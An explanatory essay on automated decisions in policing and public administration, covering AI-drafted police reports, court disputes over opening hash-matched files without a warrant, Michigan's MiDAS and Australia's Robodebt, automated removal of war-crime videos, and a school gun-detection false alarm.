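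The ACLU argues that the contamination of officers' memories cannot be solved even in theory. That seems too pessimistic. If an officer dictated her own recollection before she saw a draft, the draft might still influence her later, but the dictation would record what she remembered without it.

#### What Draft One keeps

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version, so the draft disappeared when the officer pasted the text into her report and closed the window. The logs showed that she had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what she had changed.

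An Axon product manager told police customers that Draft One does not save its drafts "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches". Axon gave Ars Technica a different reason, that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which police save only the final report. A colleague of the product manager also compared it to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of what she types. EFF replies that the officer's own drafts come from one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. EFF is right, because the software's draft shows what wording the officer was given, while her own discarded drafts show only how she changed her mind.

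Some departments could not list the reports that involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 written over about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

### State laws and prosecutors' refusals

Utah was the first US state to regulate these reports, and California was the second. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and California's *Penal Code section 13663* took effect in January 2026.

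| Requirement | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Report says that AI helped to write it | Yes | Yes, and names each program |
| Officer confirms having reviewed it | Yes | Yes, and verifies that the facts are true |
| Agency keeps the first draft | No | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report |
| Agency records who used AI and which footage | No | Yes |

Under Utah's law, a defence lawyer learns that software was involved but may have no way to find out what it contributed. California's law addresses that problem. Before that law passed, EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it.

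California's law still leaves some gaps. It requires agencies to keep "the first draft created", so if an officer generates a second draft and works from that one, the agency might not have to keep the version that influenced her. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This is fair, since she did not write it, but it probably makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that she contradicted herself when the draft and the report differ. The lawyer should still be able to ask where a sentence came from.

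The California law applies to tools that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types a few facts into an ordinary chatbot. HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* describes a federal case in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative" of an encounter. A judge criticised the practice in a footnote to a ruling, and the article says such reports did not match body-camera footage.

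Many states have no such law. SmarterArticles reported in October 2026 that Wyoming required neither disclosure nor retention of drafts, although police in three of its cities were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence.

Prosecutors can set their own rules, because police need them to bring charges. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecutor's office refuses to accept any police narrative produced with AI, though it hopes the tools will become reliable enough. Others have been less strict. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, urged caution in September 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

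King County prosecutors refuse AI-assisted police reports, so they don't have to separate the officer's words from the software's. This works only if officers admit to using the software, because if 92 experienced supervisors could not recognise AI-assisted reports, prosecutors probably can't either.

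## Can police open a file that only a computer has examined?

Federal appeals courts in the United States disagree on whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has matched to a known illegal one. Three require a warrant and three do not. The dispute comes from cases about child sexual abuse images, in which software can report a customer's file to the authorities before anyone has opened it.

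An officer who opens such a file is checking the machine's work, much like the officer who compared Dunn's photograph with the shop's still. But the police already had both of those pictures, so comparing them did not intrude further on Dunn's privacy. Opening a private file is itself an intrusion, and if the software was wrong, the officer may be looking at an innocent family's photographs.

### How a file reaches the police

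The judges in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a ruling from the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, describe how Google finds known images:

1. A trained employee looks at an image, decides that it shows child sexual abuse and gives it a standard category.
2. Software calculates the image's *hash*, a string of characters that serves as its digital fingerprint. Google puts the hash and the category on a list.
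3. When another customer's file looks suspicious, software calculates its hash and checks the list.
4. If the hash is there, Google sends the file, the hash and the category to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that runs a national tip line.
5. NCMEC passes the report, known as a CyberTip, to the police.

If the hash isn't on the list, an employee looks at the file before Google decides whether to report it. If the hash is on the list, Google may report the file without anyone opening it. Yahoo's policy in the same case was to have a person look at every file.

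Google sent 547,875 CyberTips in 2020, according to *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it.

A person has therefore judged the picture, though not this customer's copy. That is more human involvement than in Dunn's case at 9:02, when the only earlier human decision was a rule about scores.

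### What a match proves

In *exact matching*, two files match only if their hashes are identical. Google apparently used a method called MD5 in Brillhart's case. It turns a file of any size into a hash of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so there are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible hashes. Any change to the picture file produces a different hash.

Courts are right to trust exact hash matching, but one of the figures they often cite would not justify that trust. The Eleventh Circuit cites a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash at less than one in a billion, and a state agency's manual that puts it at one in about 9.2 quintillion. If a company checked a billion lawful files against a list of ten million hashes, it would make 10¹⁶ comparisons, and an error rate of one in a billion would produce ten million false matches. At one in 9.2 quintillion,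 the chance of even one false match would be about one in a thousand. MD5 has so many possible hashes that the chance of an accidental match is far smaller still.

But an exact match shows only that two files are the same. If the first employee mistook a young-looking adult for a child, every later match will repeat her mistake. A match also doesn't show who put the file in the account. Brillhart claimed that his roommate had framed him, and the jury had to use other evidence to decide whether that was true.

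Exact matching is easy to defeat because cropping a picture or saving it at a lower quality changes its hash completely. *Similarity matching* is designed to catch these altered copies. A simple form shrinks each picture to a grid of 64 squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. The software then counts how many of the 64 digits differ between two pictures. A resaved copy might differ in two places, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. The company chooses the maximum number of differences that counts as a match, such as five. A higher cutoff catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

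According to the D.C. Circuit, Google's proprietary video tool, CSAI Match, flags exact copies, slightly modified copies, and videos that mix known illegal footage with other material. A flag from such a tool may not show whether the resemblance is real or what the rest of the video contains.

Even a tiny error rate can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a similarity tool wrongly flags one lawful file in a million. If it scans a billion lawful files and correctly flags 9,000 illegal ones, it will also flag 1,000 lawful ones, so one flagged file in ten will be lawful. A court would therefore need to know what share of flagged files are lawful, as well as how often the tool flags a lawful file.

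### The private search rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private people acting on their own. A courier who opens a parcel and finds drugs therefore has not violated the sender's constitutional rights. Under the private search rule, police may then repeat the courier's search without a warrant, but they need one to search further.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Freight company employees opened a damaged package, found white powder in plastic bags inside a tube, and called a federal drug agent. The Supreme Court allowed the agent's inspection because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance was in the package".

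Police may examine material more carefully than the private person did, but they may not examine anything that person left unexamined. In an earlier Eleventh Circuit case, FBI agents examined a box of suspected child pornography for longer than FedEx employees had, and the court found no violation. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a private party opened a misdirected package of films and read the explicit descriptions on the boxes without watching the films. The Supreme Court held that government agents exceeded the private search when they watched them.

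In *Jacobsen*, the package was already open and the agent already knew what he would find. The Court did not have to decide which fact mattered more. An exact hash match raises that question, because the officer has good reason to know what the file contains even though nobody has opened it.

### Is the file a closed container?

| Court | Decision | Does a hash match let police open the file without a warrant? |
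|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | *Reddick*, 2018 | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee) | *Miller*, 2020 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (California and other western states) | *Wilson*, 2021 | No |
| Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | *Maher*, 2024 | No |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper*, January 2026 | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit (Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia, the Carolinas) | *Lowers*, March 2026 | No |
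| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart*, July 2026 | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson*, July 2026 | Undecided |

The most recent decision to require a warrant came from Virginia. The Fourth Circuit found that local police had violated the Fourth Amendment by accessing files without one, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026).

In Brillhart's case, Google reported four files from his email accounts in 2021. Employees had looked at three of them, and software had matched the fourth. A police officer in Fort Myers opened all four without a warrant, and federal agents used what she found to get warrants for his home, car and accounts. The agents could probably have obtained those warrants without the fourth file, since Yahoo's staff had separately identified 241 images and videos from his accounts. On appeal, the court still had to decide whether Google's software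 had "searched" that file in the legal sense.

The court held that the software had already examined the file. In the judges' view, Google had used a computer so that a second employee would not have to confirm what the first had already concluded. They added that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had likewise reasoned that, because hash matching is nearly perfect, police learn nothing new by opening the file.

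The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope. The Eleventh Circuit identifies three reasons in their decisions and rejects each.

#### Is a hash like a label?

The courts that require a warrant compare a hash to the film labels in *Walter*, because both give police a reason to think they know what is inside without showing them the contents.

The Eleventh Circuit replies that software calculates the hash from the file itself. This is a good answer on reliability, because a customer cannot simply choose a file's hash the way anyone can put a misleading label on a box of film. But the judges overstate the point when they write that the hash "is the content". As they explain in a footnote, MD5 irreversibly condenses larger files, so nobody could rebuild the picture from the hash's 32 characters. The officer knows what the picture shows only from a label,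 the category that an employee gave it after seeing it.

#### Does the officer learn anything new?

A single category covers many different pictures. The Ninth Circuit stressed that an officer who opened the files learned details about the victim and the sexual acts that the company's report did not include.

The Eleventh Circuit looks at which items the private party examined, not how closely it examined them. It cites *Ackerman*, a 2016 decision by another appeals court. AOL's software had matched one of an email's attachments, but NCMEC went beyond that private search by opening the email and three other attachments that AOL had not examined. In Brillhart's case, the officer opened only files that an employee had viewed or Google's software had matched.

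The distinction fits the earlier cases well, but in those cases a person had usually looked at the item before the police did. To apply the distinction here, a court must already have accepted that a match is a way of examining a file, which is what the two sides dispute.

#### Whose copy did the employee see?

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Brillhart could not have complained if police had illegally searched a stranger's account. The Fourth Circuit reasons that the reverse must also hold, so an employee who looked at a stranger's copy of a file cannot have reduced anyone else's privacy in their own copy.

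Suppose police know that Dunn keeps a copy of a certain book in a locked drawer. They can read the same book in a library, but that doesn't let them open his drawer. The comparison supports the courts that require a warrant, but it also shows a weakness in treating a file as a container. The drawer might also hold letters or medicine, while a file that exactly matches a known picture holds only that picture.

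The Eleventh Circuit relies on this exactness, reasoning that the match shows the suspect's account contains the same file that the employee judged earlier. This is persuasive if the Fourth Amendment mainly stops police from learning private facts, because the officer already knows the only fact the file could reveal. But if the amendment also protects people's control over their own papers, the officer needs a warrant however little he would learn.

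The two courts had different evidence before them, which may explain some of their disagreement. The Eleventh Circuit had uncontested testimony that two files with the same hash are the same file, while the Fourth Circuit said it had "no record evidence" that the technology was exceedingly reliable. Better evidence alone probably would not have changed the Fourth Circuit's decision, because its argument about personal rights doesn't depend on how accurate the match is.

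### Did the government make the company search?

The private search rule applies only if the search was private, which is also in question in the case of Michael Gasper, a Snapchat user in Wisconsin. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video as known abuse material, and nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched it before it reached the police. An officer then opened it without a warrant.

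In a brief supporting Gasper, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026), a nonprofit group, argues that Snapchat was effectively acting for the government. Companies face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report abuse material and up to $1 million for later ones. The group says these fines and the risk of lawsuits push companies into scanning.

The fines are weak support for that argument by themselves. They punish companies for failing to report what they have found, so a company that never scanned would have less to report and less to be fined for. For this reason, the D.C. Circuit describes Google's scanning as voluntary. The threat of lawsuits is stronger support, because a company could be sued for hosting material it failed to find.

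The group also argues that even if Snapchat's scan was private, the officer went beyond it by being the first person to watch the video. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026 and applied the private search rule.

### Altered copies and new images

The cases in the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits all involved exact matches, but Stephen Johnson's case in Washington did not. In October 2020, CSAI Match flagged videos in his Google Drive account, and Google sent 19 CyberTips covering about 220 files. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened them. Because the tool also flags modified and mixed videos, the D.C. Circuit could not tell whether any of Johnson's files was identical to one on Google's list. The court knew of no other court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match, and it declined to do so.

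The courts that require a warrant to open a file after an exact match would also require one after an inexact match, since police are then less sure what the file contains. One practical advantage of this rule is that an officer doesn't have to understand a company's secret software to know whether he needs a warrant.

For the courts that rely on near-certainty, the answer should depend on how the file differs. If a customer has only resaved an illegal video at lower quality, an officer who opens it learns almost nothing new. Prosecutors could argue that the rule still applies, but they would need evidence of how often such matches are wrong. If one flagged file in ten were innocent, as in the invented example, it would be hard to claim "virtual certainty".

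Mixed videos are a bigger problem. If a two-minute illegal clip appears in an hour of footage, an officer who watches the whole video sees 58 minutes that no employee has viewed and the list does not cover. This resembles *Sparks*, a 2015 case in which the Eleventh Circuit held that an agent went too far by watching a video that the private party had never watched.

Prosecutors could respond by citing another of that court's cases, in which a private search of one box on a shrink-wrapped pallet justified a search of the other twelve because they were all one package. The comparison seems weak because an hour of somebody's recordings can reveal far more than a dozen similar boxes. If the company could tell police where the match began and ended, an officer could watch only that part.

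#### An image nobody has seen before

An *AI classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate whether a new image belongs to a category. It raises a harder question because it can flag a picture that is not on any list and that no employee has seen.

The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search needs human involvement, because an employee had already looked at the picture in Brillhart's case. Its reasoning would be difficult to extend to a file that only a computer has examined. Suppose a father photographs his child's rash for a doctor and a classifier flags the picture. An officer who opens it learns whether it is illegal, which nobody knew before. The people who labelled the classifier's training examples had only judged other pictures.

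Courts accept an exact match because it connects the file to a picture that a person has judged. A classifier's flag is a prediction, and even a very accurate classifier could be wrong about a large share of the files it flags if illegal images are rare. This weakens the argument a prosecutor might make that a good enough classifier also gives virtual certainty. The argument for requiring a warrant is therefore much stronger for a classifier's flag than for an exact match, even for someone who agrees with the decision in Brillhart's case.

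Under the process that Google described in that case, an employee would look at the father's photograph before the company reported it, because its hash would not be on the list. She could recognise the mistake and stop the report. If she instead judged the picture illegal, police could repeat her search without a warrant, even in California or New York. The difficulty arises only if a company reports images that a classifier has flagged but no employee has viewed.

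The same is true of hash matches. Companies could end most of these disputes by having an employee open every matched file, as Yahoo did. The employee could catch mistaken reports before the police became involved, but customers would gain no privacy, because a stranger at the company would see the file instead of an officer.

### Why a match can support a warrant

Even where police may not open a matched file without a warrant, they can usually use the match to ask a judge for one. Probable cause requires much less than certainty, and an exact match to a picture that a trained employee judged illegal should easily meet that standard.

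Strong evidence of what a search will find normally allows police to get a warrant, but it does not replace one. Officers who are convinced that a house contains stolen goods must still ask a judge before they go in, except in an emergency.

In Johnson's case, Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of the reported videos without a warrant, then drafted an application to search the whole Google Drive account. A prosecutor asked him how Google reviewed and matched files, and told him to apply first for a warrant to open the reported ones. In the new application, Sullivan admitted that he had watched some of the videos but did not describe what he had seen. The magistrate judge still found that the application established probable cause.

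One application would have covered all 19 reports, so the burden on the police was modest. Applying also makes someone ask how the matching worked, which matters most when the match may be inexact. However, the judge reads a description of the match and does not see the file. He can notice when the police leave out the type of match, but he has no way to tell whether a Google employee misjudged the original picture.

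Requiring a warrant to open the file could delay the human check that would help an innocent person. If a match establishes probable cause by itself, police might apply to search the person's account or home without first opening the file. They would then discover a mistaken label only after the larger search. A judge can avoid this by first authorising police to open only the reported file, the permission sought in Sullivan's second application.

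### Why the evidence can survive an illegal search

Courts do not automatically suppress evidence after a violation. They suppress it mainly to deter police misconduct, and they make exceptions when suppression would deter little. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court created the *good-faith exception*, which lets prosecutors use evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued.

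The magistrate judge refused to sign Sullivan's warrant because he thought Google's private search had made it unnecessary. Sullivan then opened all the files without a warrant, used them to get a warrant for Johnson's Google Drive account, and used what he found there to get another for Johnson's home. A jury convicted Johnson, and the trial judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison.

The D.C. Circuit assumed, without deciding, that opening the files had required a warrant, but it still upheld the convictions. The court reasoned that police can rely on a judge who wrongly tells them they don't need a warrant, just as they can rely on one who wrongly issues a warrant. That is a fair extension of *Leon*, since an officer who is unsure whether a warrant is needed should ask a judge, as Sullivan did.

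The court also relied on the *independent-source doctrine*. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), police illegally entered a warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and returned to seize the drugs. The Supreme Court held that such a second search is allowed if it is genuinely independent of the illegal one. The D.C. Circuit compared the magistrate judge's advice to the warrant in *Murray*.

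This comparison is strained because the officers in *Murray* had a warrant when they went back, while Sullivan never had one. If viewing the files required a warrant, as the court assumed, Sullivan needed one for the second viewing as much as for the first. Good faith explains the result better, and the government did not argue the independent-source point on appeal.

The good-faith exception also lets a court uphold a conviction without deciding whether the search was legal, as happened here, so the next officer in Washington has no clear rule to follow. The exception should help less where an appeals court has already required a warrant. An officer in Virginia who ignores the March 2026 ruling will find it hard to claim that he reasonably misunderstood the law.

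### Did the user have any privacy to lose?

Some judges would avoid the argument about matching. In a separate opinion in Johnson's case, Judge Randolph wrote that Johnson had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the files, because Google had told him in its terms that it might monitor his content and would report child pornography. He compared Google's software to a drug-sniffing dog. A Wisconsin appeals court had taken a similar approach to Gasper's Snapchat account, but the state's supreme court relied on the private search rule instead.

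The dog comparison helps explain why a software scan may not be a search. It is weaker support for opening the file, because police ordinarily need a warrant to open a suitcase after a dog reacts to it.

The argument about terms of service became harder to make in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search by acquiring a phone user's location data from Google. Randolph distinguishes that case on the ground that phones generate location data automatically, while a person chooses to store child pornography. But this assumes that the flagged file is illegal. The father with the photograph of a rash agreed to the same terms and never chose to store child pornography.

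Adam Blocker has asked the Supreme Court to resolve this. In May 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, held that he had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by accepting a company's terms. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (October 2026), Hughes, Fidell and colleagues ask whether such terms can authorise a warrantless government search after *Chatrie*. At a minimum, they want the Seventh Circuit to reconsider.

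### Where the question stands

The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled whether a hash match counts as a private search. In April 2026, Gasper asked the Court to review his case. Wisconsin at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response in May. It then scheduled the petition for its September 28 conference, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026) reports that Wisconsin opposed review, calling the case a "poor vehicle" for resolving the disagreement because the state court had ruled before the prosecution was over and suppression would not affect the prosecution anyway. These reasons support waiting for another case but don't show that the lower courts agree.

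On October 5, the U.S. Supreme Court sent several cases back to lower courts for reconsideration, but Gasper's was not among them (*Order List*, 2026). If the Court declined to hear his case, it would not be endorsing the Wisconsin decision. Police would still be free to open a matched file in Florida but not in California.

That difference would remain even if Blocker won. The ruling could establish that people keep their privacy rights when they accept a company's terms, but police could still argue that the company's software had already examined the file.

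## What happens when an automated decision takes effect before anyone reviews it?

When an automated decision takes effect before anyone reviews it, a later review can return money that an agency wrongly took. But it may come too late to save a deleted video, and it cannot undo an armed police stop. Acting first can also shift the burden of proof to the person affected. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia used software to find fraud and debts, then left people to show that the findings were wrong.

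When a company reports a customer's file without opening it, it also lets software act first, but the police still have to investigate before anyone goes to court. Michigan's software could investigate a case, decide it and collect the money.

### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had cheated. Two rulings, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), describe how it worked:

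1. MiDAS compared the income a claimant had reported with employers' records. It could average a quarter's pay over every week of the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks.
2. If the figures disagreed, it flagged the claim and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply.
3. It made a finding of fraud if the claimant chose certain answers or did not reply.
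4. It sent the claimant a notice of the finding.
5. It collected repayments and penalties by intercepting tax refunds and taking money from wages.

The program could complete these stages automatically, and staff could also carry out any of them except producing the questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information.

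An agency that accuses someone of fraud would normally have to show that the person meant to mislead it. A mismatch between two sets of figures is little evidence of that, and failure to answer the questionnaire may be none at all, yet in MiDAS that silence was enough to complete the case. If 40 percent of honest claimants and 40 percent of dishonest ones ignore the questionnaire, for example, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1, so it should not change anyone's view of whether a claimant committed fraud.

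In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that Teddy Broe never saw the agency's messages. They went to an online account he had stopped checking because he was no longer receiving benefits. The agency demanded more than $8,000, intercepted his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late. It later reconsidered, decided in his favour and returned the money.

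In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time through its website. He had a right to a review, but the agency did not have to finish it before collecting, and it took his tax refund the following June. It reviewed the information he had sent only after that, and concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing. It cancelled the finding in September 2015 and repaid him.

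#### How often the findings were wrong

The 93 percent error rate for accusations without human review comes from a state review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), officials were reviewing about 28,000 cases from those years and had reversed 47.5 percent of the ones they reviewed in 2017. That rate is lower than 93 percent and close to the 44 percent error rate for accusations involving a human reviewer, so many of these cases may have involved one.

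State auditors also found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The error rate among all findings was probably lower than this suggests, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. By 2023 the agency said that computer errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public (2023). If they were all among the 53,633 cases, about three in four accusations were wrong.

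Missing data caused some of the errors. According to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data often left MiDAS without all the information it needed. An employee who checked a finding against the same incomplete file could have made the same mistake. This may be one reason so many accusations were wrong even when a person was involved.

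#### What the state could repay

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people in Bauserman's position could sue the state for damages. The majority found that the ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy for taking someone's property without a fair hearing. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have applied an older legal test and refused damages in this case.

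Michigan had to pay $20 million under a settlement that a court approved in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The claimants' lawyers say more than 3,000 people share the money (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). That averages less than $6,700 each before legal fees.

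Most of the 40,000 people were not eligible for the settlement. It covered only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, so someone who spent months fighting a false accusation but lost no money would get nothing. An earlier ruling had also excluded people who sued more than six months after the state first took their property.

### How Australia created debts by averaging

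Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same flaw as MiDAS, but it averaged income over a year instead of a quarter. The government started it in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11. Officials compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Where the two differed, the scheme could spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

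Benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight. Mia, an invented worker, earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of 13 fortnights at work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
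| Income in each of 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight without work | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid in each of those fortnights | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

The averaged income reduces Mia's benefit by $450 a fortnight, which is half of $900. Over 13 fortnights this creates an alleged debt of $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. To disprove it, she has to find payslips or bank statements that may be five years old, perhaps from an employer that has since closed.

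Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But a researcher who wrote a report for the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that many benefit recipients don't work steady full-time hours. The method was therefore less reliable for them. Students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

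The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission as saying that people suffered trauma "on the off-chance they might owe money".

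Review helped some individuals but did not stop the Robodebt scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging, but the government kept using the method until 2019. Each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt, so thousands of others with the same kind of debt had to appeal themselves or pay.

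A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the following year the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, much of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government announced a further A$475 million in compensation. Money can make up for most of a wrongly collected debt, but the commission also heard from mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

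In both schemes, people had to disprove a calculation that they might not have been able to see or understand. The same problem arose when Britain's Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls recorded in its Horizon accounting system.

### How removing a violent video can destroy evidence

Automated decisions can also remove evidence before the people who need it know it exists. Social media companies use software to find violent and extremist videos, some of which show war crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* quotes YouTube as saying it uses "cutting-edge machine-learning technology" to do this.

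Software that removes violent videos may have trouble telling propaganda from evidence. A militia might post a video of an execution to frighten its enemies, and a witness might post the same video to expose the killers. A human reviewer could look at who posted it and what they wrote about it, but if the software removes the video as soon as it goes up, that review happens after the removal, if at all.

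Companies have good reasons to act quickly. A violent video can distress viewers, humiliate victims and help an armed group recruit. Once other users have copied it, removing the original achieves much less. Governments also press companies to remove such material. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online gives them one hour to comply with an official removal order. Human Rights Watch (2020) says it is understandable that platforms remove material that promotes violence, but wants them to archive it for investigators.

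Facebook videos can be important evidence. Alexa Koenig, then executive director of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook video was "at the very heart" of the International Criminal Court's case against Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The videos helped prosecutors obtain a warrant for his arrest, which they might not have obtained if Facebook's software had removed every copy within minutes. Al-Werfalli died before a trial, so no court ruled on how much the videos proved.

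#### How much has disappeared

Groups that keep their own records can measure some of the loss. Human Rights Watch checked the social media evidence cited in its reports between 2007 and 2020 and found that 11 percent was no longer online. The Syrian Archive, a project of the nonprofit Mnemonic, had catalogued nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos by June 2020. It estimated that 21 percent of them, about 370,000, were no longer available.

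These figures are imperfect measures of the harm from automatic removal. Some videos disappeared because users deleted them or closed their accounts, and many probably showed nothing that a court would need. But both groups could count only material they had already found. Human Rights Watch said that platforms had sometimes removed evidence before investigators knew about it (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). Nobody outside the companies can count those videos, and they could be the most serious loss because no one had a chance to copy them.

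#### Whether a later review can recover a video

A reviewer can restore a removed video if the company has kept a copy. However, the person who posted it often has to ask, and a witness in a war may be dead, in prison or afraid to contact a foreign company. The company may also refuse. EFF says that YouTube took down hundreds of thousands of videos documenting atrocities in Syria and refused to restore them.

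Several arrangements in 2026 can help to preserve such material:

- **European law.** The regulation with the one-hour deadline also requires companies to keep the terrorist content they remove under it for six months. The authorities can use it to investigate terrorist offences, and a court can use it to review the removal. But war crimes investigators may not start work until years later, and a company does not have to keep a video under this law if it removed it only for being too graphic.
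- **Independent archives.** Mnemonic copies videos from Syria and other conflicts before they disappear. An archive can save only what its staff find in time, and may not have information that only the platform holds, such as the account's login records.
- **Professional standards.** Koenig's centre and the UN human rights office produced the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to collecting and preserving online evidence so that courts can rely on it. The guide is for investigators and does not oblige companies to keep anything.

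Keeping everything would also create dangers. When Human Rights Watch (2021), Mnemonic and other groups asked platforms to preserve evidence from Afghanistan, they also asked them to protect the people connected with it. A video that identifies an abuser may also identify the witness who filmed him. Companies could reduce this risk by immediately removing a video from public view and storing a copy that investigators can obtain only with legal permission. This would preserve most of the benefit of fast removal, but would do little to help an investigator who didn't know what to ask for.

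### How police came to act on a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of chips, and software from the company Omnilert had mistaken something in his hand for a gun. Several people had checked the alert before the police arrived, though people often describe the police as having acted on an unchecked alert.

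Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The Baltimore Banner adds that the company's staff had looked first.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring team judges that the image shows a gun and forwards it. The alert goes to school and police staff. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a county police employee review the alert and cancel it. |
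| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal, who has not noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The district's rules required three trained reviewers to confirm an alert before their department called the police, and in this case they caught the mistake within two minutes. The principal had received the alert only for information, but nothing stopped her from contacting the police herself, so officers could arrive without the reviewers' approval.

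Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She noticed the text announcing the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. The investigators thought zooming in on a phone could make someone miss that text. The inspector general also found that fifteen people had received the alert, and recommended reviewing that number and giving staff more training.

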